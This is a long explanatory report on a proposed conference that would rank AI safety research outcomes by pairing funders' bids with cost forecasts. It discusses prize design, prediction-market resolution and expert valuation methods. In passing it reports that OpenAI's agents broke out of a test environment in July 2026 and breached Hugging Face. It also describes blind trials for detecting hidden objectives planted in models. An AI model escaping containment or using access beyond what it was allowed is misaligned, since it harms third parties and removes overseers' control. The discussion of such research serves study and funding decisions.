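# Auctions and Prediction Markets for Ranking AI Safety Research by Cost-Effectiveness

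## A conference that would rank research outcomes by value and cost

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, especially harm a society could not recover from. Some researchers test how AI models behave, build tools to monitor and restrain them, or try to understand how they work internally. Others work on laws, treaties and institutions. A line of work with its own goal and methods is called a research agenda, and the field doesn't have enough money or skilled people to pursue every agenda. A funder who wants the most safety per dollar needs a way to rank agendas.

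Economists have tools for both halves of that problem. Auctions can show how much people value something, and forecasting contests and prediction markets can show what they expect to happen. In 2026 Ben Pomeranz, a newcomer to the field, proposed a conference that would use both kinds of tool. Researchers and funders would bid for research results, forecasters would estimate what each result would cost, and the organisers would publish a list of the results ranked by value for money.

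### Why safety research has no price list

Nobody can count the successes of safety research the way a hospital can count the patients who recover on a drug it buys, because most of the harm the research is supposed to prevent lies in the future. If a catastrophe never comes, there is no way to observe which papers helped to prevent it.

Prices can rank ordinary goods by value, but they give little guidance for safety research. Most published safety research is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so no single buyer has a reason to pay what the work is worth to all the others. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an essay by Berger and Oehlsen setting out the views of the field's largest funder, describes companies' commercial incentives to invest in safety as comparatively weak and gives that as a reason for philanthropists to step in.

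Experts also disagree. Berger and Oehlsen recall two papers from groups that their organisation had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens, while the other found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The papers examined somewhat different conditions, but a funder trying to price work on biological misuse would have drawn opposite lessons from them. For some interventions, it is unclear even whether they help or harm. Berger and Oehlsen also quote a programme director who wondered in 2020 whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it by favouring developers in places with laxer standards.

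Good bets can look unpromising at the start. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a summer programme that some students ran as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows, and a ranking made in 2019 would probably have missed the programme. Now called MATS, it takes around 100 scholars at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

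### Who decides at present

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a public grantmaking platform, last updated on 1 November, puts Coefficient's giving at $409 million in 2025 and a projected $1 billion in 2026. All the funders in the digest together total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so Coefficient's share is roughly 72% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. These shares are rough because the totals count some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and leave out spending by AI companies and most governments. The $1 billion also covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. The next largest funders for 2026 are the OpenAI Foundation, at an estimated $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, at $200 million.

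Funding is even more concentrated among donors than among organisations. Coefficient's funds come mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker on Manifund's list, recommended $63 million in grants in its main 2026 round, of which Moskovitz supplied $29 million and Jaan Tallinn $34 million.

In the letter, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, describes its habit of equalising marginal returns, which means moving money between causes until the last dollar in each does about the same good. Coefficient then funds opportunities that clear the resulting bar. Applying this rule takes grantmakers' time, which Berger calls scarce. In technical AI safety alone, Coefficient made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. Berger also wants Coefficient to pay less attention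 to marginal trade-offs and more to large goals, since many of its best grants began with staff recruiting a founder for an organisation that did not yet exist. A list ranked by cost-effectiveness fits the older approach better, though a list of concrete goals could also help with the new one.

Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has since done. Only part of any such sum would go to AI safety, but the new donors would face the same question with less experience.

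### What Pomeranz proposed

Pomeranz, who posts as bpomo, makes the proposal in a few dozen lines of *bpomo's shortform*, a thread of brief posts on the discussion forum LessWrong. Pomeranz modeled it on the list of unsolved problems that the mathematician David Hilbert drew up in 1900, which gave other mathematicians definite targets for decades. Experts already rate safety agendas in surveys, but Pomeranz wanted something more specific than a rating of a whole field.

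The organisers would first invite excellent researchers, thinkers and funders for a day or more. Each should have a worked-out view of how AI could go wrong and how their own work would help, and the views should differ widely. Pomeranz's examples range from China policy and grassroots organising to specific control protocols (procedures for using an AI model safely even if it is trying to cause harm) and singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that some researchers apply to neural networks. The guests would open with their best arguments for why more people should join their line of work. They would then have many one-to-one conversations, in which each pair would look for the points that would settle their disagreement, or try to change each other's minds.

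Next, the guests would write down the outcomes they want, as specifically as they can. "Scalable oversight", a research agenda on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, would be too vague. Pomeranz preferred a statement of which transcripts from inside AI companies a monitoring system must cover, and what percentage of each kind, but conceded that this example was also bad. If outsiders could not check whether someone had achieved an outcome, other researchers would criticize the wording and help fix it. Pomeranz thought an incentive might encourage this but did not know what kind.

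The last two steps, an auction and a set of forecasts, are each proposed with a "maybe". Attendees would state how much they would pay for each outcome, as a percentage of Coefficient's 2026–2028 dollars or in some other unit. Later, forecasters would estimate the total labour and other resources each outcome would take. Comparing the bids with the estimates would produce the ranked list, which the organisers would publish as a short web page or a LessWrong post. A longer companion document could include the evidence and arguments that persuaded people, the rough calculations behind their bids, and outcomes that attendees valued highly but could not specify precisely.

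The proposal needs to define its unit more carefully, because Coefficient also pays for global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient's commitments to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell at $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. If Coefficient's spending on catastrophic risks stays at $1 billion a year, one percent of that spending over the three years is $30 million, or $75 million if the budget includes the GiveWell commitments. The choice would not affect the ranking if every bidder assumed the same budget, because it multiplies every value by the same factor, but it would affect whether an outcome is worth its cost. The budget could also shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have much of their wealth tied to AI,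 and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years.

### Benefits, drawbacks and doubts

Pomeranz claims that the conference's main benefit would be to give researchers direction. A researcher who now says "I work on scalable oversight" could instead name the outcome a project is meant to achieve and explain how the project would help achieve it. Important researchers might also change their minds at the event and move to better work. The organisers could use records of the discussions to publish the strongest case for each agenda, which newcomers could read before choosing one.

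Cash prizes for some outcomes are another possibility, though Pomeranz calls this tricky. At least one funder is willing to offer a large sum for a result it has described. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies examine one another under independent supervision.

Pomeranz weighs these benefits against the difficulty of structuring the event well, its cost, and the other things the guests could have done with the time. A published list might also discourage people from exploring ideas that nobody has thought of yet. Pomeranz doubts that this effect would be large, since people who already ignore the field's priorities are unlikely to start following them just because someone presents them more clearly. That seems right for independent-minded researchers, but the list might still discourage others, especially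 if funders come to choose projects only from it.

Pomeranz says elsewhere in the same thread that some safety work might do harm, a difficulty the proposal does not address. A good test of whether a model is well-behaved can also be used as training material, which may make models look safer than they are and help companies move faster. Control research could also do harm by preventing incidents that serve as warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better controls might have stopped the breach, but it would then not have drawn attention to the danger. Someone who takes this view seriously might pay to prevent an outcome that another bidder would pay to obtain, and the auction as described does not allow negative bids. Funders face the same problem. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked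 a panel of outside organisations for positive, negative or abstaining opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, because people disputed whether the good would outweigh the harm.

Pomeranz thinks the idea is quite good but is unsure what the conference would produce. Asked to guess, Pomeranz named, with low confidence, the ranked list, the longer document, better-informed attendees and perhaps prize money. Pomeranz also gave about a 30% chance that the most important result would be something substantially different. There are no known reports of such a conference, held or planned, and the thread did not mention one as of late October 2026. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, wrote the questions in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* for an "AI safety strategy summit" that October, but the summit has no known link to Pomeranz's idea.

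### The basic terms and three invented outcomes

A verifiable outcome is a research result described so exactly that outsiders can agree whether anyone has achieved it. Three invented ones will serve as examples throughout:

- **Outcome A:** an independent reproduction of 20 named interpretability papers, interpretability being the study of a model's inner workings.
- **Outcome B:** a method that finds planted hidden objectives in 9 of 10 test models in a blind trial. The organisers of the trial secretly train each model to pursue some goal, and the people using the method do not know what the goal is.
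- **Outcome C:** one common incident-report format used by three AI developers for a year.

Outcome A mostly requires labour. Outcome B requires a discovery that may not be possible, and Outcome C requires the consent of three companies, which may not agree even if paid.

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain an outcome. It measures the outcome's value to that person, not the cost of achieving it. Cost-effectiveness is the value of an outcome divided by the resources needed to achieve it. The following calculation uses invented bids and costs and a budget of $3 billion.

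| Outcome | Bid (share of budget) | Bid in dollars | Forecast cost | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | $6 million | $2 million | 3 |
| B | 1% | $30 million | $20 million | 1.5 |
| C | 0.1% | $3 million | $0.5 million | 6 |

The bidders value B most and C least, but the cost forecasts reverse the order, so C ranks first and B last. An error in those forecasts can therefore matter as much as an error in the bids.

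Pomeranz does not explain how to get good forecasts. One standard method is a scoring rule, a formula that rewards forecasters according to how close their forecasts were to what happened. A simple rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone achieves Outcome A by the deadline, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.04, and one who gave it 0.5 incurs 0.25. Another method is a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. For a contract that pays $1 if Outcome A happens and nothing otherwise, a price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance near 30%. Both methods need resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a forecast or bet. Some economists would go further and use market predictions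 to choose the projects, an arrangement known as futarchy.

Whether the procedure would work depends first on whether researchers can describe what they care about in terms that outsiders can check. If they can't, the list will hold only what is easy to describe. The bids may also be unreliable, because attendees would be naming shares of Coefficient's money rather than their own, and many of them would be hoping to receive some of it. Forecasters would have to estimate the cost of discoveries that nobody has made, including some that may be impossible at any cost. Even with honest bids and good forecasts, it has yet to be shown that dividing the bids by the forecast costs gives a number that should guide spending when people disagree about what the danger is.

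## Writing research outcomes that can be checked

"Scalable oversight" names a research agenda, and nobody could say when researchers had finished it. Attendees at Pomeranz's conference would have to replace such names with results that outsiders can check, by writing resolution criteria for each one. People who run prediction markets and research prizes routinely write such criteria, and their disputes show what can go wrong.

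### The parts of a checkable outcome

A checkable outcome has six parts: the thing measured, a threshold, a deadline, a judge, the evidence the judge will use, and a rule for unclear cases. One aim of scalable oversight is to help people catch mistakes by an AI system that is better than they are at a task. This invented outcome covers that aim:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Thing measured | The share of wrong answers that reviewers with AI assistance catch, when the answers come from a model that outscores those reviewers on the same kind of problem |
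| Threshold | At least 80% of wrong answers, with false alarms on at most 10% of correct ones |
| Deadline | 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | Three experts whom the organisers name in advance and who have no tie to the team |
| Evidence | All the problems, answers and reviewers' verdicts, which the team must publish |
| Unclear cases | The judges drop any problem whose correct answer they can't agree on, and the trial doesn't count if fewer than 100 problems remain |

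Choosing what to measure needs the most care. Pomeranz's example sets the percentage of transcripts that a monitoring system must cover, but a monitor could read every transcript, raise no alarms and still pass. Adding a number doesn't help if it's unclear what is being measured, as in "improve US AI policy by 5 percentage points". The threshold also needs its limit on false alarms, because reviewers could catch every mistake by marking every answer as wrong.

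If the rules don't specify what evidence will settle an outcome, whoever runs the contest can end up deciding the result. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI agents that bet on the American exchange Kalshi, excluded a market that depended on a ranking of AI models. The rules didn't specify which ranking to use, and the well-known leaderboards can disagree on the same day, so the exchange would have settled the market by picking a leaderboard.

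### Rewriting Outcome B

A first draft of Outcome B might be "a reliable method for detecting hidden objectives in AI models". Each change below closes a loophole in that draft.

| Change | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|
| Require success on 9 of 10 test models | A team could call its method reliable after one success |
| Have outside organisers plant the objectives in secret | A team could test its method on models whose objectives it already knew |
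| Mix in 10 ordinary models and allow one false alarm | A team could report a hidden objective in every model and always be right |
| Make the team name each objective, and have judges compare the answer with a sealed description | A team could notice that someone had altered a model without learning what the model was after |
| Discard models that reveal their objective when asked directly | A team could pass without any new method |
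| Bar access to the training data | A team could read the objective in the training files |
| Allow one entry per team per trial | A team could keep guessing until it got lucky |
| Use a recently released model as the starting point | A team could succeed only on toy models |
| Set a deadline, and say what happens if nobody runs a trial | Forecasters could argue forever about whether the outcome had failed |

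The limit on entries makes it harder to pass by repeated guessing. Suppose the team only had to answer yes or no for each of the 20 models, and did so by flipping coins. It would get at least 9 of the 10 planted models right with probability 11/1,024, and it would have the same chance of raising at most one false alarm on the ordinary ones. Both would happen together about once in 8,700 tries. A team that could enter 50 times a day for two months would have roughly a 29% chance of passing at least once. Having to name the objectives makes lucky guesses much rarer, but repeated entries would still let a team learn from its scores.

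The final version might read:

> By 31 December 2028, a team names the objective planted in at least 9 of 10 test models and reports an objective in at most 1 of 10 ordinary models mixed in with them. Organisers with no tie to the team prepare all 20 from a model that an AI company released within the previous year. Before the trial, they replace any test model that does not pursue its objective or that reveals it when asked directly. The team may examine the models' weights and outputs but not their training data, and may enter each trial once. The organisers name three judges in advance to compare the answers with sealed descriptions, and at least two judges must accept an answer for it to count. The organisers then publish the models, descriptions and answers. If nobody runs a trial by the deadline, the outcome is void rather than failed.

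This version is much easier to judge than the first draft, but narrower. It excludes methods that need the training data, even though an AI company checking its own models would have that data.

### Eighteen proposals on one scale

Writing criteria this carefully for dozens of outcomes would take a lot of expert time. A faster approach is to write one general question and adapt it to each project. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes a 2026 attempt to do this for 18 AI safety proposals that were openly seeking donations. The forecasts came from an AI forecasting tool made by FutureSearch, which also published the paper.

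The company used AI agents to search funding sites for open proposals. They found about two dozen, and the final 18 had funding requests of between $50,000 and $2.9 million. The general question was whether a named outside actor would, by the end of 2028, take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on the project's work. The company specified the actor and the action for each proposal. The work had to be produced after 1 August 2026, and passing citations would not count.

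The forecaster estimated the chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the money or the full amount. Other funders might still give if this donor did not, so the difference between the first and last estimates is meant to show what the donation itself would add. All 54 forecasts together cost $57. These are seven of the 18 proposals:

| Proposal | Outcome, shortened | Full amount | Chance at $0 | Chance at full amount |
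|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians outside the US sign its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its tools for verifying how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
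| Forethought | Two official policy documents use its research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% |
| PauseAI US | 10 members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% |
| Tarbell Center | Official proceedings cite two pieces of journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

The shared scale is a probability, so it can't show which success would be worth more. The exercise doesn't establish how many parliamentarians' signatures are worth one official evaluation, and FutureSearch warns readers not to treat the order as a ranking of merit. The funding amounts also differ. ControlAI has the largest gain, 31 percentage points for $1 million, but AI Safety Camp gains 10 points for a twentieth of the money.

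Some of the low forecasts reflect the criteria more than the quality of the work. In its rationales, FutureSearch notes that many AI companies and institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, but the outcome requires them to name the tools in an official evaluation. The AI Futures Project published its two best-known reports before August 2026, so new official citations of those reports would not count. A rule about mergers could have covered Timaeus, a research group on the list that had already merged into a larger organisation with its own funding.

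FutureSearch also left out proposals that did not fit the question, such as Mox, which is a community resource, and Doom Debates, which tries to raise public awareness. The benefits of such projects are spread over many people, and no official body is likely to act on the projects by name. A funder who relied on the general question would not see them in the results.

Nobody can score the forecasts until the end of 2028. For comparison, FutureSearch gave three of the proposals, with the same criteria, to a general-purpose AI agent. The agent's estimates of the chance of success without a donation differed from those of FutureSearch's own forecaster by 4 percentage points for Transluce, 16 for ControlAI and 17 for the GPAI Policy Lab. The agent had accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, while the forecaster counted only those who met the criteria. For the GPAI Policy Lab, however,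 the agent found favourable evidence that the forecaster had missed. Gaps of 16 and 17 points are larger than the full effect of funding on ten of the 18 proposals, so clear criteria did not make the estimates precise enough to compare most of them.

### Goodhart's law

FutureSearch chose to forecast uptake because impact is hard to measure and people disagree about it. Uptake is a reasonable substitute as long as nobody is trying to maximise it. A measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target (Goodhart's law). If donors began to pay for official citations, some groups would shift time from work that deserves citations to seeking them.

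Careful wording reduces this problem but can't remove it. A method could pass the final version of Outcome B by recognising traces that planting an objective leaves in a model, and then fail on an objective that arose by accident in ordinary training, which is the kind funders care most about. A trial on models with accidental objectives would come closer to what funders want, but nobody would know the right answers, so there would be no sealed description to check answers against. Outcome C is easier to check than B, but it is also easier to satisfy without achieving anything, since three companies could adopt a common incident-report format and then report nothing.

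Outcomes that are easier to check may be further from what people value. This is a problem even in mathematics, where results are unusually easy to check. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can, announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

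The proof relied on a carefully constructed outside force acting on the fluid. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the official problem statement allows such a force, but that most experts were thinking of a fluid without one. Three mathematicians soon showed that the breakdown disappears when the force is removed. Luis Silvestre, a specialist, considered the Clay problem settled and the more important problem still open. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach, thought it reasonable to include a force because all known fluids are subject to one. A prize that paid automatically under the official statement would have rewarded this proof, even though most experts had a different problem in mind.

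### How research prizes deal with the gap

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians before it can win a prize. The institute alone decides whether a solution meets these conditions and how to interpret the rules. If a counterexample exploits a special case and the problem survives rewording, the institute may award a small prize instead of the full one. This provision does not cover Navier–Stokes, because the rules treat an answer in either direction as a possible full solution.

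Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled and promised an unhurried evaluation. A computer had already checked the proof, but the institute wants more than correctness. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December acknowledged that the prize rules were written when computer checking was much less developed, but defended their emphasis on human understanding. The institute will apply the same standard to the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in November. AI safety funders could copy the discretion to require more than correctness more easily than the two-year wait, which would use up most of the 2026–2028 budget period that Pomeranz suggested for the bids.

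The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for AI researchers, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers planned in advance for ways contestants might game this criterion. A contestant could have faked the pattern by swapping the right and wrong answers, so the organisers paid people to check a sample of each winning task. They also tested entries on private models that contestants could not use, to catch tasks that exploited the quirks of one family of models.

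The contest drew 99 entries. The organisers gave 11 of them third prizes of $5,000, but no entry met the criteria for the five $20,000 second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize. They therefore paid out $55,000 of a planned $250,000. A prize with a high threshold costs the sponsor little when nobody reaches it, but the sponsor also doesn't get the result it wanted.

Some of the winning results did not hold in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that only four tasks still showed the original pattern in the standard test. On others, performance fell at first and then improved as models grew. The winners had met the criteria with the models available to the contest, but a funder looking for problems that keep getting worse with scale would have needed another condition, such as a second test on the next generation of models.

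A contest can also offer separate prizes for valuable work that its scoring criteria miss. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, launched a contest in using a neural network's weights to estimate what it will do. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says this matters for safety because running a capable model on many test inputs may never reveal a rare and dangerous behaviour. A computer scores the entries, but a high score may come from heavy tuning that teaches researchers nothing. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) therefore add awards of $10,000 and $20,000, which ARC gives at its discretion to the method that most improves understanding. Contestants improve their chances of winning these awards by explaining in writing how their method works.

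The organisers also tightened the rules between rounds. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), code that was acceptable in the first phase could lead to disqualification in the second, and the daily limit on entries fell from 50 per team to 10. A trial round like this would suit Outcome B, because people trying to win are the best placed to find loopholes.

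People value some outcomes that nobody can specify, and Pomeranz would list these separately in the companion document. This is better than dropping them or forcing them into a poor measure, but most readers would probably see only the short list. Attendees could reduce this problem by bidding on both the aim and its checkable version. For example, if they offered 3% of the budget for knowing what any model is really trying to do and 1% for Outcome B (both figures are invented), readers would see that B captures only a third of what the bidders want.

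### Who settles disputes

Prediction markets have the most experience of settling disputes about wording. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, explains that Kalshi's staff check each result against sources named in the rules, with a committee for ambiguous cases. Polymarket, a rival exchange, uses a system called UMA. Someone proposes a result and puts up a deposit, and the result stands unless someone else challenges it within a set period. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on it, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit money. People challenge about 1.5% of proposals.

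In one of those disputes, Polymarket traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. The rules specified a judge and a deadline but did not define "suit". When Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, traders disagreed about whether he was wearing one. The token holders voted "no", and many traders protested.

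AI systems can now do some of this judging. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five AI models 259 disputed Polymarket markets and let them search the web for information from before the final decision. The best model agreed with UMA's decision 89.58% of the time and the worst 71.43%. These figures measure agreement with the token holders, who may have been wrong.

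In a second test, the models saw only the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had ended in dispute, and tried to pick out the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from later events and conflicting reports, and that the wording of the rules is not decisive. The test can't fully support that conclusion, since the models may have missed ambiguities that a trader would notice. But it suggests that organisers should not expect an AI review of their criteria to find every problem in advance.

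Kota tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions with known answers, 59% of them "no". When the models voted separately, with votes weighted by confidence, they were right 83.43% of the time. When they debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some switched from correct answers to confident wrong ones. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.87% of the time. Current models would probably do better, since the ones tested were small or older.

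The result suggests having AI judges settle the clear cases and people decide the rest. This might work for Outcomes A and C, which a judge could check largely by reading published reports. But only 10 of Kota's questions concerned science and technology, so the test provides little evidence about how accurate AI judges would be on research outcomes. Someone has to run the trial to settle Outcome B, so reading isn't enough.

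People would still have to judge the difficult cases, and in a field as small as AI safety, potential judges are often also potential winners. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran an earlier contest for ideas on getting AI models to report honestly what they know. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* records that the judges would have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but the rules made him ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. Pomeranz's attendees would write the outcomes, bid on them and often pursue them, so the organisers would need a similar rule and some judges who had not attended.

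## Asking experts how much outcomes are worth

Once the attendees have agreed on the wording of an outcome, they have to decide how much it is worth. Some might exaggerate to win support for their own work. Well-designed auctions can discourage this, but honest answers can be unreliable too. Two people with the same opinion may understand the question differently, and one person may give conflicting answers when the organisers ask the same question in two ways.

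### Three meanings of a bid

Pomeranz, posting as bpomo, suggested bids "in percent of 2026-2028 cG dollars or some other valuation". An attendee could read this as a request for the highest price worth paying, a division of the budget, or a comparison between outcomes. The table shows how one attendee might answer under each reading, using the invented values and costs from earlier and a budget of $3 billion.

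| Reading of the question | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price worth paying | 0.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of the budget to set aside | 0.07% | 0.67% | 0.02% |
| Value compared with C | 2 | 10 | 1 |

The attendee has the same opinions in every row, but the organisers could draw different conclusions from them. If they divide the highest prices by the forecast costs, they get the same ranking as before, with C first and B last. If they divide the amounts set aside by the forecast costs, all three outcomes score 1, because an attendee who wants an outcome sets aside what it will probably cost. Outcomes the attendee would not fund score 0, so the organisers would learn which outcomes the attendee would buy, but not which are the best value.

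An attendee might instead divide 100 points in proportion to value per dollar. C offers four times as much value per dollar as B, so it would get four times as many points. B costs 40 times as much as C, so if the organisers then divided the points by cost, they would count cost twice and make C look 160 times as good a buy as B.

Comparisons of value avoid the double counting. Dividing the relative values of A, B and C (2, 10 and 1) by their costs puts the outcomes in the right order, but someone has to put a dollar value on at least one of them to determine whether any is worth buying. If the attendee values C at $3 million, the comparisons imply $6 million for A and $30 million for B.

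The highest price a funder would pay has a different limitation, since no bid can exceed 100% of the budget. Very large bids also understate an outcome's value, because a funder would give up its weakest grants first and its best grants last. A funder would therefore bid less than ten times as much for an outcome that is ten times as valuable, if the larger bid would use up most of its budget. This understatement hardly matters for bids near 1% of the budget.

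The organisers could prevent most misunderstandings by asking: "If someone could deliver this outcome for certain, and it would not otherwise happen, what is the most that Coefficient should pay for it? Ignore what you think it would cost to produce." If the question left out "it would not otherwise happen", some attendees would value an outcome less because they expect somebody to achieve it anyway, and others would not.

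### Comparing items in pairs

People may find it easier to say how many times as valuable one item is as another. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere asked for such comparisons from six researchers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. They compared 15 pieces of research, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory, and each spent an hour or two on the task.

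Sempere's app chose which pairs to compare using merge sort, a standard sorting method that prevents anyone from ranking X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Merge sort needs at most 45 comparisons for 15 items, while comparing every pair would take 105. A person's answers can still be inconsistent about how much more valuable one item is than another. For example, they might imply that one paper is 60 times as valuable as another through one chain of comparisons, 20 times through a different chain and 25 times when the two are compared directly. Sempere would take the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31.

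The real conflicts were often larger. One researcher's chain of comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when comparing the two directly, the researcher said 33 times. Another researcher took particular care to be consistent, yet one set of comparisons implied that two works differed in value by a factor of 10, and another set implied a factor of 50,000. The geometric mean of such answers may be far from anything the researcher believes.

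The six researchers broadly agreed on the order of the works but disagreed about how much more valuable one was than another. One researcher's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so the best work was worth about 126,000 times as much as the worst. Another's spanned 12.6, a ratio of about 4 trillion. The average was 7.6, or roughly 40 million to one. At that ratio, an attendee who bid the entire $3 billion for the best item would bid about $75 for the worst.

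Pomeranz's list depends on how much more one outcome is worth than another, not only on which is worth more. Outcome B costs 40 times as much as Outcome C, so even if everyone agrees that B is worth more, the organisers need to know whether it is worth more than 40 times as much.

Attendees would also be valuing their own work. In Sempere's study, one participant valued one of their own forum posts well above what the others did, but gave another of their own posts one of the lowest valuations, so the study doesn't show a general bias towards one's own work. Sempere had hoped to treat the group's average as a good estimate of the true value and have forecasters predict how the group would value new projects. After seeing the answers, Sempere preferred to look for better ways of asking first.

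### Nine grants and six researchers

In 2022, Sempere tried a longer procedure in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. In 2018, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had made nine grants of more than $10,000 to reduce risks from AI. Sempere asked six researchers, at least four of whom had taken part in the earlier study, how much difference each grant had made compared with the others. They were to judge the grant rather than the project, since some projects would have found money elsewhere. They left cost out so that anyone could later divide their answers by each grant's known size without counting cost twice.

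The researchers began with the pairwise app, this time entering ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. Five of them then used a tree of reference items, comparing the grants in each category with one reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. One participant also guessed that such a year reduced existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) by 0.03%. A guess like that converts every comparison in the tree into an absolute reduction in risk.

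Each researcher then saw both sets of answers and gave a best guess. About a month later, the researchers discussed the grants as a group for an hour and then divided roughly 100 points of value among the grants. Some found this easier and less painful than comparing pairs.

The two initial methods often gave conflicting answers. Five researchers used both methods on nine grants, and in 19 of the 45 resulting pairs of ranges, the two ranges did not overlap. For one researcher this happened with six of the nine grants, and for another with only one. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow, since many spanned only a factor of ten. The instructions may have contributed, because they did not make clear whether a range should cover what a grant might have achieved or only the uncertainty about its average effect.

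Many participants assigned most of the value to a single grant and almost none to several others. One assigned 71% to a $429,770 grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, 3.3 times as much as to the next grant. If research outcomes follow the same pattern, ranking the top few items correctly will matter far more than ordering the rest, and a mistake about one of them could lose more value than all the other mistakes combined.

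Participants also disagreed about how much harm some grants might have done. Sempere had not planned for this, and it ruined some of the combined estimates. A geometric mean multiplies the answers together and takes a root, so it only works with positive numbers. If one person values a grant at 10 and another at −2, the product is −20, which has no real square root. An ordinary average would give 4, but with that method one enormous estimate could outweigh everyone else's. Pomeranz's organisers would face the same choice if they allowed negative bids.

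The exercise took 20 to 40 hours in total, including Sempere's time, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere expected the work to grow in proportion to the number of grants, because evaluators could sort them into groups and then compare the groups. Each participant spent two to three hours on nine grants, so a conference with 36 outcomes would need 8 to 12 hours from each attendee. That would fill a whole day, not counting time for talks or for attendees to try to persuade each other.

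For important decisions, Sempere recommended slower methods that spell out how a project leads to its benefits. Sempere sketched an estimate of the effect on existential risk of GovAI, which received the Oxford grant. Sempere put the chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence before 2030 at 12%, the chance that it would then be built in Britain at 30%, and the chance that DeepMind would then be the builder at 90%. In that case, Sempere estimated, GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good result from 50% to 55%.

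Multiplying these chances by the 5-point improvement gives a reduction in risk of about 0.16%. Sempere reported 0.081%, apparently because the calculation also multiplied by the initial 50%. Readers can find this mistake because Sempere wrote down every step, which a bare bid would not have shown. When Sempere replaced the single numbers with ranges, including a wider one for the improvement, the estimate rose to 0.52%. An explicit model can be as uncertain as a comparison, but it lets other people see which assumption to argue about, which is a good reason to publish the attendees' rough calculations, as Pomeranz suggested.

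### Exchange rates against a single unit

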